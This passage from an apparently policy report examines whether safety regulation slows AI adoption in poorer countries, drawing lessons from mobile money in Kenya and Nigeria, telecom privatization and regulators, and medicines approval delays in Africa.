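| Governments, on services to the public | How far each obstacle limits use | Skills and connectivity | No |
| Governments, on internal use | How far each obstacle limits use | Data quality and availability | Only in part |

The firm survey gives the best evidence that regulation is not the main obstacle, since managers could have chosen it and more of them chose something else. But each firm could give only one answer, so a rule that was every firm's second-biggest problem would not have appeared in the results. Kenya, Nigeria and India also had no general AI law that firms could have named as an obstacle. Managers may have answered "too expensive" when a rule had raised a tool's price, or "concerns about privacy or security" when the obstacle was a privacy law.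 The survey also covered only existing firms, so it missed any start-up that never opened because it couldn't get a licence.

The government survey covered 57 economies, of which 24 were low-income or lower-middle-income, so one economy's answer changes that group's result by about 4 percentage points. Officials rating obstacles to internal AI use could cite a lack of policies, guidelines or standards, and some did. They could also choose a single item that combined privacy, ethical, legal, security and social concerns, but no option let them say there were too many rules. The survey therefore provides good evidence that records scattered across paper files and old computer systems hinder AI use, but almost no evidence on whether regulation does.

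Regulations unrelated to AI safety also hinder firms. In Bangladesh, businesses name the cost of complying with regulations among the top obstacles to adopting new hardware or software. The World Bank is concerned here with licensing, taxes and customs procedures. Some firms struggle to get the foreign currency or credit card they need to pay for access to a foreign company's model. Ethiopia requires a new firm to prove that it leases an office before it can get a tax number, which shuts out digital businesses run from home. A government could repeal rules like these without changing its AI safety requirements.

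Poor access to electricity, devices and the internet limits AI adoption in lower-income economies. Fewer than half the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023, and about three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts. A smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income in low-income countries, compared with 4 percent in high-income countries. More than two-thirds of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Some of these obstacles can be reduced even where incomes are low. When Kenya removed its 16 percent value added tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled. In Mali, improving the reliability of a health workers' app more than doubled the chance that they completed their minimum number of home visits.

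### When a safety rule becomes the binding constraint

Each obstacle removes some potential users, and a safety rule can deter only those who remain. Suppose a country has 1,000 rural clinics, of which 300 have a working internet connection, and half of those, or 150, have the money and trained staff to use a triage chatbot. If the paperwork for a safety rule makes the chatbot not worthwhile for one in five of these, 120 clinics adopt it. Repealing the rule would add 30 clinics, while keeping the rule and doubling the number of connected clinics would add 120, if the same proportions held.

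Now suppose that ten years of investment have connected 900 clinics and that 80 percent of them have the money and staff to adopt AI. Without the rule, 720 would adopt. The same paperwork now deters 144 of them, nearly five times as many as before, because more clinics have the connection, money and staff they need.

The example assumes a rule that deters a fixed share of users. A licence that nobody can obtain would stop all 150 clinics today, however bad the connections are elsewhere. Poor infrastructure is therefore no reason to accept a badly designed approval process.

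The other obstacles have also eased in some places, though national averages don't show it. Penda's clinics had electronic records, trained staff and a tool that cost pennies, so a ban would have stopped them from using it at all. The trial suggests their patients would have lost little in the short term, but patients could lose much more from a ban if a better model produces a clear benefit. The loss would have been clearer in education, at least for the 12 schools in Port Loko.

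Larger firms are probably the next group that safety rules could hold back. In the six surveyed countries, firms with 20 or more workers trail their American counterparts by only 6 points in basic digital tools such as websites, messaging and business software, but by 24 points in using AI at all. Most of them have the basic tools, so management, money, data or the law must be holding them back. They are also the firms most likely to use AI to screen loan applicants or handle customers' records, which safety rules tend to cover. AI use among Kenyan and Nigerian firms rose from under 5 percent to about 40 percent in three years, so a rule that has little effect when passed could be holding firms back before anyone reviews it.

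## Mobile money: who was allowed to offer the service

Mobile money lets people store and send money by phone without a bank account. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper who also sells phone credit, and the agent transfers the same value in electronic money to the customer's phone. The customer can then send it by text message to someone else, who exchanges it for cash at a nearby agent. Aron (2017), in *'Leapfrogging'*, attributes the rapid spread of these services to costs. Rural bank branches are too expensive to run for people with tiny balances, but those people buy their own phones, and telecom companies already sell them credit through shops almost everywhere.

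Companies other than banks were therefore best placed to offer the service, and each government had to decide whether to let them handle the public's money. Governments decided differently, and there are now nearly two decades of results to compare, whereas AI laws are too new for such a comparison.

### Kenya's six months of scrutiny

The best-known service is Kenya's M-Pesa. Vodafone, a British phone company, first designed it with British aid money for repaying small loans. This was hard to fit to the lenders' systems, so the team adapted the service for the many Kenyans who already sent wages from the city to relatives in the countryside. In 2006 only 19 percent of Kenyans had a bank account, but just over half owned a phone or could use one belonging to family or friends.

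The sequence of events below comes from two sources. *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) is a case study by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, written with the Central Bank of Kenya. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora, 2015) is a history published by the GSMA, the phone companies' trade body.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | Vodafone and its Kenyan associate, Safaricom, run a pilot, with the central bank's knowledge |
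| August 2006 | Safaricom asks the central bank about launching a money transfer service |
| September 2006 | The central bank asks for more information |
| December 2006 | Safaricom submits a detailed plan for controlling risks |
| January 2007 | The central bank's lawyers conclude that M-Pesa is not banking |
| February 2007 | The central bank issues a letter of no objection |
| March 2007 | M-Pesa launches nationally |
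| December 2008 | The finance minister asks for an audit |
| January 2009 | The government publishes the findings and clears M-Pesa |
| August 2014 | Formal regulations for payment services appear |

The central bank worried that M-Pesa might be an unlicensed bank, that criminals might launder money through it, and that the technology might fail. The legal question came first, because Kenyan law allowed only licensed banks to take deposits. The central bank's lawyers decided that M-Pesa would not take deposits. Customers would keep control of their money, and agents would buy their electronic money in advance, so nobody would extend credit. Safaricom would not lend the money out, and neither customers nor Safaricom would earn interest on it.

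This opinion depended on Safaricom keeping customers' cash in a trust account at a commercial bank, where trustees controlled withdrawals and Safaricom could not use the money to run its business. The balance had to equal the electronic money in circulation, and Safaricom reconciled the two every day. If Safaricom went bankrupt, its creditors could not claim the money. The trust account also made the service legal, because without it Safaricom could have lent the money, and lending the public's deposits is part of how Kenyan law defines banking.

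Safaricom monitored suspicious transfers and kept an electronic trail to guard against money laundering. Customers could send at most 35,000 shillings (about $450) at a time and 50,000 shillings (about $650) a day. Muthiora adds that a cap on balances discouraged people from using their phones as bank accounts.

The check on M-Pesa's technology was weaker than it looked, because the British consultancy that did it, Consult Hyperion, had also developed the software. Consult Hyperion tested the system's encryption, backups and reporting, and it passed every test. When the government cleared M-Pesa in 2009, it cited an external audit of the information systems, presumably this one.

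At first the central bank planned only to tell Safaricom that a future payments law would apply to M-Pesa. Safaricom, with Vodafone's investment at stake, pressed for more certainty, so the central bank issued the letter of no objection. The letter required Safaricom to protect customers against fraud, lost money, lost privacy and poor service; guard against money laundering; keep records and give them to regulators in whatever format they required; and obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers. After the launch, Safaricom sent the central bank monthly reports and sought approval before adding services such as salary payments. Kenya had no mobile money law, but Safaricom met more requirements before its launch than many AI companies meet today, and it had asked for some of them in writing.

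M-Pesa had 175,000 customers by June 2007 and 4 million by September 2008. Commercial banks complained that they could not use agents as Safaricom did, and that a company outside banking regulation was running a large payment system. In December 2008 the finance minister, John Michuki, said that he didn't know whether M-Pesa would "end up well" and asked the central bank for an audit. The central bank was judging a service it had approved, but it had some outside evidence, including a survey of more than 3,000 customers, over 80 percent of whom were happy with M-Pesa. The audit exposed gaps in supervision, and the central bank began to examine how long money sat in accounts and how Safaricom dealt with complaints.

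Zain, Kenya's second-largest phone company, accused the central bank of favouring Safaricom. Zain had applied in October 2008 to launch a service called Zap and had no answer by mid-December. But Zap launched in February 2009, about four months after the application, whereas Safaricom had waited about six. The central bank used the same template for every operator's letter, but this did not undo Safaricom's head start. *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion* (Ezechukwu, 2021) argues that Kenya's case-by-case approach gave Safaricom a dominant position, which can leave customers with little choice and the economy exposed if one company fails.

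### Twenty-two countries compared

Kenya might have succeeded for reasons unrelated to its central bank. The best-known attempt to find out is *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015), which assessed how widely people had adopted mobile money in 22 developing countries where companies had launched it. The study classed rules as heavy mainly if they made banks lead the service or restricted telecom companies, and often also if they set strict identity checks or limited who could be an agent.

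| Outcome | Countries | Countries with light rules | Median income per person | Median agents per 10,000 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took off fast | 8 | 7 | $1,007 | 27.6 |
| Grew slowly | 3 | 1 | $1,871 | 9.5 |
| Failed | 8 | 1 | $2,296 | 2.7 |

Two other countries had started too recently to judge, and one had too little data. Services among the failures had existed for a median of 63 months, while the fast group took a median of 17 months to take off, so the failures were not simply newer. If rules made no difference, a split this lopsided between the fast group and the failures would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. Evans and Pirchio conclude that heavy regulation is usually fatal to mobile money.

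That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Mobile money took off fast in seven of the nine countries with light rules, but another country that adopted light rules could not expect the same odds, because the study deliberately included roughly equal numbers of successes and failures.

The study's classification of countries also depends on judgment. Uganda counts as having light rules, although a telecom company there needed a licence and a partner bank. Madagascar counts as having moderately heavy rules because a telecom company needed an exclusive partnership with a bank. Mobile money took off fast in Uganda and failed in Madagascar, and it is hard to say whether someone who did not know the outcomes would have put the two countries in different categories. Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire are another reason for caution. They share a regional central bank and the same rules, which the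 study classifies as light, but mobile money took off in Côte d'Ivoire and failed in Burkina Faso.

Poverty is the more serious complication. Mobile money is most useful where roads are bad and banks scarce, and governments in such places may regulate lightly because they have little to lose. Evans and Pirchio say that their data cannot separate the effect of light rules from that of poverty. It helps a little to compare only the poorest countries. Among the countries where mobile money took off fast or failed, eight had incomes of no more than $1,033 per person. It took off in four of the five with light rules (Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe, but not Burkina Faso), and in one of the three with heavier rules (Bangladesh, but not Haiti or Madagascar). Mobile money still took off more often under light rules, but counting Uganda in the other group would narrow the difference to three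 of four against two of four.

Countries that changed their rules provide a better test, because their roads and banks changed much more slowly than the rules did. Sri Lanka began in 2007 with a service built around banks, which was not widely used. In 2011 its central bank allowed non-banks to offer mobile money, and the largest phone company, Dialog, launched a service in June 2012. A year later Dialog had a million customers, though only a fifth were active, and 11.4 agents for every 10,000 adults, compared with 2.7 in Kenya at the same stage.

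Ghana's original 2008 rules required a bank-led service with at least three banks. Ezechukwu describes research which found that banks then had little incentive to invest, while the phone companies that did invest could not take charge. In 2015 Ghana let phone companies apply for licences. By 2024, 81.2 percent of Ghanaian adults had an account with a bank or mobile money company, according to Intelpoint's *Kenya led 40 African countries with 90.1% account ownership in 2024*. Much else changed in Ghana over those years, so the new rules alone cannot explain this figure.

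Letting non-banks offer mobile money is not always enough for it to succeed. In 2014 India created a licence for "payments banks", open to phone companies and supermarket chains, but barred these banks from lending and capped their deposits. Of the 11 companies that won preliminary approval in 2015, only four were still operating in 2018, and the payments banks were making losses. Indians now make phone payments on a huge scale through UPI, a system that connects ordinary bank accounts. Mobile payments can evidently work through banks once most people have bank accounts, which most Kenyans did not in 2006.

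### Nigeria bars the phone companies

The Central Bank of Nigeria published its mobile money rules in 2009, before any service had started. The rules allowed banks and other companies to lead a service, but not telecom companies. Accounts of Nigeria often say, incorrectly, that only banks could lead one. The central bank argued that telecom companies had no experience with financial rules and would endanger the financial system. They could carry messages for other companies' services but could not run their own.

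About 40 companies applied, and 18 won preliminary approval on condition that they build and test a service within three months. Two met the deadline. M-Pesa's pilot, by comparison, had lasted about a year. By 2014 the central bank had issued 21 licences, but many of the non-banks could not afford to build the technology or recruit agents. The phone companies already had thousands of shops, and a 2015 survey mapped more than 8,500 across the country.

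In 2016, 76 percent of Nigerians were unfamiliar with mobile money, and 98.7 percent had never registered for it or used it. In Kenya, according to Muthiora, about 59 percent of adults were already using it in March 2014. Nigeria's central bank gradually relaxed its rules. From 2015, it let phone companies recruit and manage agents for licensed services. In 2018, it admitted that restrictive policies had kept mobile money from taking off and created "payment service banks", which phone companies could set up as subsidiaries. Two such subsidiaries received preliminary approval in September 2019.

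Mobile money in Nigeria has since grown fast, with mobile money companies handling 71.5 trillion naira in 2024, up from 46.6 trillion a year earlier, according to National Daily's *Mobile money fuels record growth in formal savings across developing economies*. The article names OPay, PalmPay and Paga, none of which is a phone company. Paga was already Nigeria's largest provider when Evans and Pirchio counted the country as a failure. So Nigeria did not need phone companies to run the service. It probably needed firms with enough money and agents, and the 2009 rule kept out those that had both at the time. This may have delayed mobile money's growth by most of a decade. In 2024, 63.3 percent of Nigerian adults had an account of some kind, compared with 90.1 percent in Kenya.

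### Which rules did the damage

The most harmful rule, in Nigeria and probably elsewhere, excluded the companies able to reach customers. A rich company could sometimes get around such a rule. Pakistan required a bank to run any mobile money service, so Telenor, a phone company, bought 51 percent of one, which a start-up could not have done. Telenor's service, Easypaisa, came to hold about half the market.

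Rules that protected customers' money do not seem to have slowed the spread of mobile money. Kenya required a trust account, monthly records and limits on transfers, and it had one of the fastest take-offs in the sample. Evans and Pirchio note that most countries where mobile money grew had few requirements beyond making providers keep a bank reserve equal to all the electronic money they issued.

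Evans and Pirchio also blame strict identity checks, but their own descriptions of the countries don't support this. Mobile money took off in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Bangladesh even though all five required full registration of every customer. It failed in Nigeria, South Africa and Haiti, which had lighter requirements for small accounts. Who could carry out the checks may have mattered more. A Kenyan could register at an agent's shop, whereas Indonesia did not let banks delegate identity checks to agents. The same requirement is much harder for a villager to meet if it means a trip to a bank.

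Delay was a drawback in both Kenya and Nigeria, but a much greater one in Nigeria. Kenya's central bank took about six months to decide on M-Pesa, while Nigerian phone companies waited about nine years for the right to offer a comparable service. Kenya's review may have been too generous to Safaricom and its auditor, but a second audit lasting three months would have taken a small fraction of the time that Nigerian companies waited.

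### Benefits, fraud and loans

Households gained from mobile money mostly because relatives and friends could send help cheaply when something went wrong. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, reports that Kenyan families with M-Pesa kept their spending steadier than others when they lost income or someone fell ill, and that M-Pesa affected poverty in Kenya in the longer run. Studies in Mozambique, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Uganda found similar protection against shocks. Tavneet Suri and William Jack, who did much of the Kenyan research, are among the review's editors, so it is not an independent check on their findings. Still, AI tools for clinics have not yet matched this record, because studies of mobile money measured what happened to families as well as how many signed up.

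*The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) reports 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025 and $2.1 trillion in transactions, about two-thirds of it in Africa. Roughly a quarter of the accounts, 593 million, were active in a given month, and one person can hold several. According to BusinessDay, the World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 40 percent of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27 percent in 2021. In low- and middle-income countries, nearly 190 million adults had no formal account other than mobile money.

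Fraud has grown along with the business. In 2008 the survey of M-Pesa customers found only occasional attempts, but Storchi now lists fraud among the industry's main problems, alongside taxes on transactions and restrictions on sending data across borders. More than half of the companies that the GSMA surveyed said that rules on identity checks and consumer protection had become more helpful to them. Companies have reasons to speak well of their regulators, but the ones surveyed also complained about other rules.

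The most important gap in oversight was in lending by phone, not in the money transfer service itself. Lenders can use a record of someone's payments to judge whether that person is likely to repay, even if the person has never had a bank account. Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa used such records to offer small loans by phone. Other lenders followed with their own apps, which they could operate without a central bank licence until Kenya introduced rules for digital lenders in 2022. Njuguna Ndung'u, who was governor of the central bank while M-Pesa was growing, presents phone loans as one of M-Pesa's achievements in *Regulation and Innovation* (2018), but warns that short-term credit of this kind "can be abused".

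More than 20 percent of adults in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda borrowed from a mobile money provider in 2024, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025). Many of these loans are tiny, and some surely help people through a bad week. But the 2007 letter set conditions only on how Safaricom moved money, not on what an app could charge a borrower or how it could collect. When a regulator approves a payment system or an AI model, it has not checked everything that other companies will build on it.

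### How far the comparison carries to AI

For AI, the closest parallel to Nigeria's mistake would be a rule restricting who may offer a service. A health ministry might let only hospitals run a triage chatbot, or require the company behind it to be local. If the firms able to reach rural clinics are neither hospitals nor local, such a rule could keep the chatbot out of those clinics altogether. A record-keeping requirement, by contrast, would probably take each clinic a few hours a month. Kenya's experience also suggests that a ministry can set conditions before there is an AI law, starting with a letter as the central bank did.

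Some features of mobile money made Kenya's task easier. The central bank had a simple way to check that customers' money was safe, which was to compare the trust account with the electronic money in circulation. A ministry has no such daily total for checking whether a chatbot gives good advice. Finding out requires following patients, and the trial at Penda's clinics followed nearly 10,000 and still could not settle the question. Transfer limits are easier to copy, since a ministry could confine a chatbot to minor complaints, much as M-Pesa handled only small sums.

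Safaricom was also a Kenyan company with a telecom licence, a national network and a great deal to lose. It wanted the central bank's approval and supplied whatever information the bank asked for. A foreign AI company might earn too little in Kenya to make that effort worthwhile, and a start-up that builds on its model may not be able to answer a regulator's questions.

A bad rule about who may offer a service may do less damage with AI than with mobile money. Mobile money is useless to the first person who signs up, because there is nobody to send money to, and a service that grows too slowly tends to collapse, so excluding the strongest companies could prevent the whole market from forming. A triage chatbot helps a clinic even if no other clinic has one, so a rule that shuts out some suppliers is more likely to reduce the number of users than to leave a country with almost none.

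The number of applicants is likely to be a bigger problem. Ezechukwu notes that individual permissions suit a regulator with few requests, but strain its staff and make equal treatment harder as requests multiply. Kenya had six mobile money services by the end of 2010. A health ministry could receive that many applications for AI tools in a month, but it would receive none for the general-purpose chatbots that nurses already use on their own phones.

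## Telecommunications: competition, privatization and independent regulators

Before the 1990s, most people in developing countries who wanted a telephone had to get it from the state. Governments had nationalized their phone companies in the 1960s, and by the 1980s these monopolies were failing. In 1981 Africa had 0.8 telephones for every 100 people and Latin America 5.5, compared with 83.7 in the United States, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten, 1999). Customers joined long waiting lists, calls failed on crowded networks, and many people without a line would have paid far more than the official price to get one.

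Economists had long defended the single phone company as a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve everyone more cheaply than several firms laying duplicate wires. Wireless technology weakened that argument, and the World Bank and other lenders pressed for change. Their advisers usually recommended that governments privatize all or part of the state company, license competitors, and move regulation from the ministry to a separate agency, which would enforce licences and settle the terms on which companies connect to each other's networks. In *The Role of Competition in Institutional Reform of Telecommunications*, Samarajiva counts more than 84 such agencies worldwide by about 2000, up from ten before 1990.

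### Results in 30 countries, then 86

Governments carried out these reforms in different combinations and orders, which let economists compare their effects. Wallsten, then at Stanford University and the World Bank, studied 30 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1984 to 1997. For each country and year he recorded whether the government had sold any of the old monopoly (the "incumbent"), whether a regulator existed outside the ministry, and how many mobile operators the incumbent did not own. He compared each country with itself over time, controlling for income, population, the risk of expropriation and trends common to all countries.

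Each additional mobile competitor was associated with almost 0.2 more fixed lines per 100 people, compared with an average of 4.45. It was also associated with about 54 more payphones per million people and with local calls that cost about one cent less, compared with an average of seven cents, though Wallsten warns that the price records are poor. Few people could have afforded to switch to these competitors. In Ghana, one mobile operator's cheapest plan cost $300 a year when average income was below $400. Wallsten suggests that mobile companies threatened the incumbent and provided a standard of comparison. A separate regulator made no measurable difference to the gains from competition.

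It made a large difference to privatization.

| Measure | Average | Change with privatization, no separate regulator | Change with privatization, separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.2 |
| Lines the network could support, per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +650 |

Payphones are probably the best measure here of access for people too poor to have a phone at home. The result for fixed lines is harder to believe, because a loss of 1.45 lines is about a third of the average, and new owners do not disconnect a third of their customers. The figure could mean that networks grew more slowly after a sale than elsewhere, or that governments sold companies that were already doing badly. The summary of the published version, *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*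 (Wallsten, 2001), still links privatization alone to lower network capacity but no longer mentions fewer lines.

In *An assessment of telecommunications reform in developing countries*, Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002) studied a larger group, 86 developing countries from 1985 to 1999. They found that privatization and competition each improved performance. Countries that combined both with an independent regulator had 8 percent more lines per person and 21 percent higher productivity than in years of partial or no reform. Countries that introduced competition after privatization ended up with fewer lines per person than those that did both at once.

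Lines per person also grew by about 5 percent a year for reasons unrelated to these policies, such as better technology. At that rate they double in 14 years without reform, and the 8 percent gain from full reform equals about a year and a half of ordinary growth. That gain is worthwhile for a policy that costs little, but most of the new lines in those years would have been added without reform.

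The two studies disagree about whether privatization helps by itself. In *Liberalizing Basic Telecommunications* (2002), Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran criticize Wallsten for measuring competition in fixed lines by counting mobile operators. But their own results for 12 Asian countries are closer to Wallsten's. Neither privatization nor competition had a clear effect alone, but the two together were associated with more lines.

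### Why an investor might want a regulator

A phone company spends heavily before it earns anything, and it cannot move its cables to another country. Maiorano and Stern (2007), in *Institutions and Infrastructure Investment in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, explain how this discourages investment. A government may promise the company a good price for calls, but once the network exists, the government gains by cutting that price, because voters like cheap calls and the company will keep operating as long as its income covers its running costs. A company that expects this will invest less.

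Suppose a company can build a network for $100 million. After running costs, the network would earn $200 million over its life if the government keeps its promise and $50 million if it doesn't. Leaving interest aside, the company expects to break even if it sees a one in three chance that the government will keep its promise. At 20 percent it expects to earn only $80 million and doesn't build, although both the company and its customers would have gained. If an independent regulator that has power over prices and that ministers cannot easily overrule raises the chance to 60 percent, the company expects to earn $140 million and builds.

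*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) finds that governments created independent regulators partly to make their promises credible as they privatized utilities. A separate agency is only one way to make those promises credible. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller 1994) compares Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and concludes that many different regulatory procedures could produce satisfactory results as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Independent courts and international trade commitments can also provide that restraint.

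New companies also need protection from the incumbent. A new company's phones are of little use if they cannot reach the incumbent's customers, so the incumbent can ruin it by refusing to connect its calls or by charging too much to connect them. In Bangladesh the incumbent was so unresponsive that one mobile network operated with no link to the fixed network. A regulator that can set the terms of connection reduces that risk for potential entrants.

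Sri Lanka tried all three reforms within a few years. Its first regulator, created in 1991, was a single official in a government department that could not afford qualified staff, and it left most licence conditions unenforced. In 1996 the government replaced it with a commission that could spend the licence fees it collected, and licensed two companies to compete with the incumbent using wireless links to homes. In August 1997 it sold 35 percent of the incumbent to the Japanese company NTT for $225 million and put NTT in charge of management. The incumbent's network grew by about 15 percent a year from 1992 to 1995 and by about 32 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. New connections were already rising in 1996, while lawsuits were keeping the two new companies from installing more than a few lines. Samarajiva takes this as a sign that the prospect of competition was enough to make the incumbent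 expand faster. He ran the regulator at the time, though, and so much changed in those years that nobody can say how much each reform contributed.

### Protecting the incumbent or policing it

Governments that sold a phone company often promised the buyer several years without competition, because investors pay more for a monopoly. Wallsten (2004) finds that these exclusivity periods raised sale prices, but that the companies then invested less in their networks. Fink and colleagues note that in Latin America, connections grew half as fast in countries that granted monopolies of six to ten years as in Chile, where the government kept the right to license competitors at any time.

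These promises of exclusivity are hard to undo, because a government that breaks one damages the credibility it wanted a regulator to provide. Sri Lanka promised not to license another company for international calls before August 2002, and ended up in a series of court cases over what the promise covered. Hong Kong and Singapore ended their exclusivity periods early but paid the incumbents compensation.

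An exclusivity clause slows adoption by keeping competitors out, while a regulator that forces the incumbent to connect its rivals speeds it up. Nigeria's ban on phone companies in mobile money had the same kind of effect as an exclusivity clause. A claim that "regulation" slowed or sped the spread of telephones is therefore of little use unless it specifies the rule.

The order of reforms seems to matter for a similar reason. A buyer who knows the regulator's powers can allow for them in the bid, whereas a regulator created after the sale has to take something from an owner who has already paid. *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?* examines 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010, and finds that creating the regulator before the sale improved access to telephones but raised fixed-line prices. Higher prices are not necessarily a failure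 of regulation, since state companies often sold calls below cost, but poor households still have to pay them. Sri Lanka agreed to let the incumbent raise its charges enough to increase domestic revenue by at least 148 percent over five years.

### How much credit the reforms deserve

Wallsten found that countries had about one fewer telephone line per 100 people once they had passed a telecommunications reform law. The most likely explanation is that bad service led governments to pass the law, not that the law reduced the number of lines. Wallsten acknowledges that bad service could also have led governments to privatize or to create regulators.

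Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2009), in *The Determinants and Impact of Telecommunications Reforms in Developing Countries*, used data on 86 developing countries from 1985 to 1999 and found that past reforms help to predict later growth in lines, and that past growth in lines helps to predict later reforms. Governments were more likely to create a regulator where the fixed network was doing badly, and more likely to allow competition in digital mobile services where it was doing well, perhaps because licences there brought in more money. A simple comparison would therefore make regulators look worse than they were and mobile competition look better. After allowing for this, they still link privatization and digital mobile competition to more fixed lines, though neither estimate is very secure. The estimated effect of a regulator is positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

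Part of that uncertainty comes from how economists measure regulation. Nearly all of these studies record only whether an agency exists outside the ministry. By that test, Pakistan and the Philippines had regulators in the 1990s and South Korea did not. But in both countries with regulators, the dominant phone company set the price of connecting to its own network, and the regulator stepped in only to settle disputes. Wallsten says his yes-or-no variable probably reflects governments' inclination to reform rather than what a regulator does. If so, privatization may have worked better with a regulator because those governments were more careful.

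Fixed lines also became a poorer measure of access as mobile phones spread, because people in low-income countries often got a mobile phone where a fixed line would never have been installed. Maiorano and Stern therefore studied mobile subscribers, in 30 low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2004. A separate regulator was associated with more subscribers, but the estimated effect ranged from about 11 percent to a tripling, depending on the method. Maiorano and Stern call the largest figure unrealistically high, and one method showed no clear effect. Neither passing a telecommunications law nor funding the regulator from licence fees made a measurable difference. Maiorano and Stern suggest that regulators may matter less for mobile phones because mobile companies usually faced competition almost from the start.

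China's experience suggests that these reforms were not essential. Its fixed network grew from 8 million lines in 1992 to 109 million in 1999, mostly through public investment by a state monopoly. India opened local calls to private companies in the mid-1990s, but a badly run licensing process and fights between the ministry and the new regulator delayed competition and deterred investors. A state with enough money and determination could evidently expand its network without an independent regulator, and creating one did not guarantee successful reform.

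### What carries over to AI

Telecommunications regulators dealt with prices and market power. They did not test whether telephones were safe, and none of these studies measures the effect of a safety requirement on adoption. The telecommunications record gives some support to Wiaterek and colleagues' argument about AI that investors prefer predictable rules, but no evidence that safety testing makes patients or teachers more willing to use a product.

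The reforms also addressed a shortage of supply. People were waiting for phone lines, so any policy that got more lines built increased the number of users. By contrast, anyone in Nairobi with a smartphone and a connection can already use a chatbot, and firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge or the cost. A regulator that attracted more AI companies to Kenya would therefore do less for adoption than one that attracted more phone companies in 1995.

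Broken government promises are also less of a problem for a foreign AI provider. An American company that serves Kenya over the internet lays no cables there, so it has little investment at risk and needs few assurances before it starts selling. The argument applies better to those who invest locally, such as the builders of the three large data centres that Kenya plans, or a hospital that reorganizes its records around an AI tool. A start-up might spend a year getting a triage chatbot approved and then lose its investment if a new minister changes the rules. For these investors, a moderately strict rule that lasts may be better than a lenient one that might be changed.

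A start-up that builds a health chatbot on a foreign model depends on the model's provider somewhat as a new phone company depended on the incumbent. The provider can raise its price or launch a rival chatbot. Sri Lanka's regulator could order the incumbent to connect a rival's calls because the company and its wires were in the country, although the incumbent fought the order in court. Kenya has no such power over a company in California. But the start-up can switch to another provider's model or run an open-weight one, whereas a new phone company had no other way to reach the incumbent's customers. Competition between providers can therefore give start-ups some of the protection that regulators gave new phone companies, provided that governments don't restrict it. A ministry that gave one company the sole right to supply AI to public clinics in return for a new data centre would repeat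 the exclusivity bargain that governments made with phone companies.

Researchers who study the effect of AI laws will face the same difficulties as Wallsten, probably in a worse form. Fixed lines grew by 5 percent a year regardless of policy, while AI use among Kenyan and Nigerian firms has risen far faster, with no general AI law in either country. Almost any law passed during such a rise would seem to have encouraged adoption. Governments may also regulate because AI is spreading quickly or because it has just caused a scandal, and either would distort a comparison between countries with and without a law. A regulator could make these studies much easier by publishing, from the start, how many applications it receives, how long each one takes and how many it refuses, since the telecommunications studies had almost no data of this kind.

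## Medicines: approval delays, unsafe products and reliance on foreign regulators

Unlike telecommunications regulators, medicines regulators decide whether a product is safe, and in poorer countries most of the products they assess are imported. Of the 3,130 medicines on Uganda's official register in 2012, 96 percent came from abroad, three-fifths of them from India, according to *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda*. A country that requires prior approval for foreign AI would face much the same task. Medicines regulation is also old enough for researchers to have measured the harm from both slow approval and weak control.

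### From the first approval to the patient

A new drug goes through up to four steps before a patient in a poor country receives it.

1. The company sends a regulator its dossier, the file of trial results and manufacturing data. A new drug usually goes first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A generic, meaning a copy of an existing drug, often goes first to the regulator in India or China.
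2. The World Health Organization (WHO) may "prequalify" the product. Its staff assess the dossier and the factory, and check that the product suits the places where clinics will use it. UNICEF, Gavi and the Global Fund, which buy vaccines and medicines for poorer countries, generally insist on prequalification or on approval by a strict regulator such as the FDA. The scheme mostly covers infectious diseases and reproductive health, so most drugs for cancer or high blood pressure skip this step.
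3. The company applies to the national regulator in each country where it wants to sell. Even a prequalified product needs this approval.
4. A health ministry, a donor or a private importer buys the drug and distributes it.

### Where four to seven years went

Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation measured the first three steps in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2016), using records on 205 vaccines and medicines that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. Typically, four to seven years passed between a company's first application anywhere and approval in the last of 20 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa.

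| Stage | Typical time | Part spent waiting for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Prequalification of a vaccine that a strict regulator had approved | 16 months | 9 months |
| Prequalification of a medicine that a strict regulator had approved | 4 months | Not reported |
| Prequalification of a generic from a country such as India or China | 27 months | 16 months |
| National approval in Sub-Saharan Africa | 1–2 years | Not reported |

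WHO took four times as long over vaccines as over medicines, partly because its vaccine team repeated factory inspections that the first regulator had already done, while its medicines team mostly did not. Some vaccine makers had also never tested their products on the immunization schedules that poorer countries use. In the two stages where the records separate WHO's time from the companies' time, companies accounted for more than half the total because they answered WHO's questions slowly. Generic drug makers usually met the FDA's standards but often fell short of WHO's, apparently because they cared more about the American market.

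National regulators then repeated much of WHO's assessment. They had some reason to check that the product arriving in their country was the one WHO had assessed, but a second full review took more resources than that check needed.

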